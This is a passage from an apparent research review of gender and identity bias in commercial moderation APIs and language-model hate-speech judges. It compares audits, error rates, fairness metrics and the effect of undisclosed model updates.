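| Service | False positive rate, all comments | False negative rate, all comments | Pinned AUC, women | Pinned AUC, LGBTQIA+ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
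| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The overall error rates come only from comments that all raters agreed on, so they probably understate the errors on ordinary comments. Pinned AUC normally overstates a classifier's performance on groups that receive a lot of abuse, but the equal shares of hateful text remove that distortion here.

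On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written and implicit hate, OpenAI's moderation service had a pinned AUC of 0.82 for women, the lowest of the eight groups. *Lost in Moderation* concludes that comments about women consistently got the most accurate moderation, which is too strong for this service. However, the score is based on only 202 texts about women, so a gap of a few points could be chance.

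Men, who were not one of the eight groups, appear only in a swap test, which exchanged "woman", "women" and "female" for the male words in 1,514 of Dixon and colleagues' template sentences and 2,294 sentences from HateXplain. The female versions tended to score higher, but the difference was small. For comparison, sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with "straight".

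A small average difference can result from larger differences that cancel out. In one published example, "Being female is fun" had an average score of 0.16 across the services, and the male version had 0.18.

The audit has no separate result for transgender people. It includes "trans" among the LGBTQIA+ terms and swaps it with "straight", which names a sexual orientation, so the swap changes both gender identity and sexual orientation. The audit has no term for non-binary people.

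The team also used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to the score by hiding different combinations of words. "Gay" was among the five strongest contributors to false positives for four of the services. "Woman" was not in the top five for any of them, but "slut" and "raped" were in Google's top five. If "raped" raises the score, a service could flag a woman's account of an assault. "Feminine" and "girls" were among the words that contributed most to Google's failures to detect hate, so words associated with women can also lower a score.

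### When equal treatment means flagging everyone

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested a later OpenAI model, text-moderation-007, along with Perspective, Google's service and one from the company Clarifai. They used Civil Comments that mention a single identity and measured what they call demographic parity:

gap = |share flagged, comments about men − share flagged, comments about other genders|

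OpenAI's gap was 0.074 for gender, compared with 0.132 for sexual orientation, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability. The formula drops the sign, so the figure doesn't show which comments the service flagged more often. "Other genders" combines women with transgender people and anyone else who is not a man. Achara and Chhabra give no significance test for the gender gap.

This gap is in flag rates, not error rates. Even a perfect classifier would show one if comments about men were more often toxic. In Borkan and colleagues' counts, about 15% of comments that mention men are toxic, and about 14% of those that mention women or transgender people. If the comments in this audit are similar, a real difference in toxicity would explain only about one of the 7.4 points. But OpenAI's flag also covers sexual content and violence, which may be more common in harmless comments about one gender.

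Google's service had the smallest gaps, close to those of a baseline that flags comments at random. A service that flags most comments about everyone will have small gaps even if it moderates poorly, and Google's flagged 58% of harmless comments in the other audit. Achara and Chhabra counted a comment as unsafe if any of Google's 16 labels scored at least 0.5, and those labels include finance, politics and religion. Raising the threshold to 0.7 made Perspective look fairer and Google's service look less fair.

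The two audits also differ on OpenAI's service, which looked the least biased in the first and the least fair in the second. They used different model versions, texts and measures, so both results could be correct.

Neither audit included the open safety classifiers that screen chatbot prompts and responses. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, lists ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Llama Guard, which grew from 7 billion parameters in 2023 to 12 billion in 2025. Results from the commercial services may not apply to these models, which developers built from general language models and trained for a different purpose. They should be easier to audit, because anyone can download a fixed version and retest it later. However, the developers of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma trained them partly or wholly on in-house data.

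### Language models as judges

A site can also ask a general language model whether a comment is hateful, instead of using a specialised classifier. The most direct evidence on how these models judge comments about women is Wang and Song's September 2026 test, in which three of four models missed more hate against women than against six other groups. The test did not cover hate against men.

Replacing only the targeted group changed the verdict in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. None of the models missed significantly more hate against transgender people than against the other groups.

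False alarms did not follow the same pattern. On the 96 harmless templates, GLM flagged sentences about women 1.2 percentage points less often than those about other groups, a statistically significant difference. The differences for the other three models ranged from −0.3 to 1.4 points and were not significant. With so few templates, one extra false alarm adds about a point, so the test could easily miss a small bias.

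The explanations suggest that the models don't apply the same rule to every sentence. GLM labelled "I really am just going to murder that woman" non-hateful because it targets an individual. Yet all four models labelled "She should be killed" hateful, although it also targets an individual and *HateCheck* classifies it as non-hateful for that reason. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict, but the two verdicts are hard to reconcile either way.

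*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* compares a language-model judge with human labels on 7,838 machine-written samples. They agreed on 86.4%. The published counts imply that the judge flagged about 18% of the harmless samples and missed about 8% of the hateful ones, so the main problem was false alarms. The judge's F1 was 0.915 for samples about men and 0.771 for samples about non-binary people.

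Nearly all of that gap could arise even if the judge had the same error rates for both groups, because F1 depends on how much of the text is hateful. Suppose a judge flags 18% of harmless samples and catches 92% of hateful ones, regardless of group. Its F1 will be 0.92 for a group with 70% hateful samples and 0.79 for a group with 30%. Separate false positive and false negative rates for each group would show whether the judge's error rates differ.

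### Prompts and missing answers

A language model's verdict also depends on its instructions. In Wang and Song's test, adding *HateCheck*'s definition of hate speech to the prompt made little difference for women, but it significantly raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's responses cited that omission as the reason for not flagging sentences it had previously flagged. Adding a definition can thus lead a model to miss more hate speech against groups the definition omits.

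*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) instructed four language models to take on 16 personality types and found that the assigned type, though irrelevant to the task, changed their hate speech labels. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to the text and found that these could also reverse a model's verdict. Neither result is about gender, but the second method could be used to study it by adding "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man" to the same comment. This would test whether a judge treats male and female authors differently, which most of the research on gender words leaves open.

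*xList-Hate* (2026) reports that different language models often disagree markedly about the same text, even when given the same prompt. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about how another will judge.

Some judges also fail to return a label. The judge in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* returned neither "hate" nor "non-hate" for 48 samples, 29 of them hateful. The published accuracy and recall are consistent with counting these as "non-hate". So few missing answers hardly change the totals, but they could create a gender gap if refusals were more common for one gender. If a model refused to judge five of 100 hateful sentences about women and none about men, counting refusals as "non-hate" would add five percentage points to the miss rate for women, while dropping them might add nothing. An audit should report refusals separately for each group.

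### Perspective's early bias and Jigsaw's response

Perspective has the longest public record of any of these services. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", and *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* reports that the words "woman" and "gay" both raised its scores. Jigsaw itself disclosed the problem, a step that Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers.

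Its first remedy was to add harmless Wikipedia passages containing identity terms to the training data, the method Dixon and colleagues had tested. Jigsaw later released about two million Civil Comments and asked entrants in a public competition based on them to reduce this kind of bias.

In 2019, *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* reported that Perspective still flagged 10.3% of 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity group. One flagged tweet said that Black girls miss out on learning "when bias drives discipline". The authors' own classifier flagged 6.9%. They assumed that politicians don't post toxic tweets, which is doubtful, and they did not separate tweets about women from tweets about men.

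By 2024, Perspective handled neutral mentions of groups better than its competitors did. *Lost in Moderation* sampled each service's false positives and attributed 6% of Perspective's to such mentions, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four. But Perspective still flagged 42% of the harmless texts in HateXplain, and in a 2026 test it flagged "Gay people are awesome", which shows that it still treats some identity terms as toxic.

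It is unclear how much of the improvement came from Jigsaw's changes, because outsiders can't run the old versions on the new tests. They will lose access to every version when the service closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw said it would accept new access requests only until February 2026 and would not help users move to a replacement. It explained that AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen.

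Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can still use these scores to compare error rates between groups, but they won't be able to score new sentences or newly swapped versions of old ones, so many swap tests will become impossible.

### Scores that change without notice

Companies retrain their services, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts no longer counted as toxic and 232 newly did, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark.

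A gender gap can change in the same way. If one study finds a gap of five points in 2020 and another finds two points in 2023, the service may have improved, or the second study may have used easier texts. Only scoring the same texts on both dates can distinguish these explanations. *Lost in Moderation* repeated its first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, so an update during the audit is less likely to explain its findings. OpenAI now offers its moderation model as "omni-moderation-latest", and Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model behind that name can change.

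Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. The Civil Comments about women in *Lost in Moderation* average 72 words, compared with 48 for its general sample. At about six characters a word, including the space, 72 words come to about 430 characters, so many of these comments probably exceed the limit. An insult past that point would go unscored, and the service would seem to miss more abuse in comments about women because they are longer.

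When a moderation service's training data is undisclosed, an auditor can't tell whether a small gender gap on public comments would stay small on new ones. In *Lost in Moderation*, Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw released, and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three collections. Amazon's service had nearly the same pattern. Both services may have been trained on Civil Comments, or those comments may just be easier to classify.

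### Whether newer models have the same bias

None of the audits that cover gender isolates the effect of model size. Some other evidence suggests that more capable models aren't necessarily less biased. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that language models' false toxicity alarms were most strongly associated with political topics, and that GPT-4 Turbo showed sharper stereotypes than less advanced models. It compared topics rather than swapping gender words.

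Some biases may also have reversed. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies how refusals vary with the group a user asks about, cites earlier work in which some newer models showed the opposite of the usual biases. This is a reason to report the direction of every gap, but it does not show that toxicity judgments about women and men have reversed.

The recent audits found little sign of the large gender gaps in false alarms that Park and colleagues measured in classifiers trained on sexist tweets. The services in the 2024 audit reacted only slightly more to female words than to male ones, and the four judges in the 2026 audit did not raise significantly more false alarms about women than about men. The comparison is loose because the early classifiers were trained on an unusually skewed dataset and the later systems are different products.

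Missed abuse is the more persistent problem. The BERT classifiers in *HateCheck* already missed more hate against women in 2020, and Wang and Song cite *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) for the same weakness in GPT-3.5. Hy4 missed even openly hateful sentences, and *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) concludes that language-model moderators also have trouble with implicit gender bias.

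All four models Wang and Song tested come from Chinese companies, so the result may not hold for Claude, GPT or Gemini. The result also leaves unclear whether the models overlook hatred of women in particular or hatred based on sex in general. Running the same templates with "men" would answer this, since the definition of hate speech Wang and Song used covers hatred of either sex.
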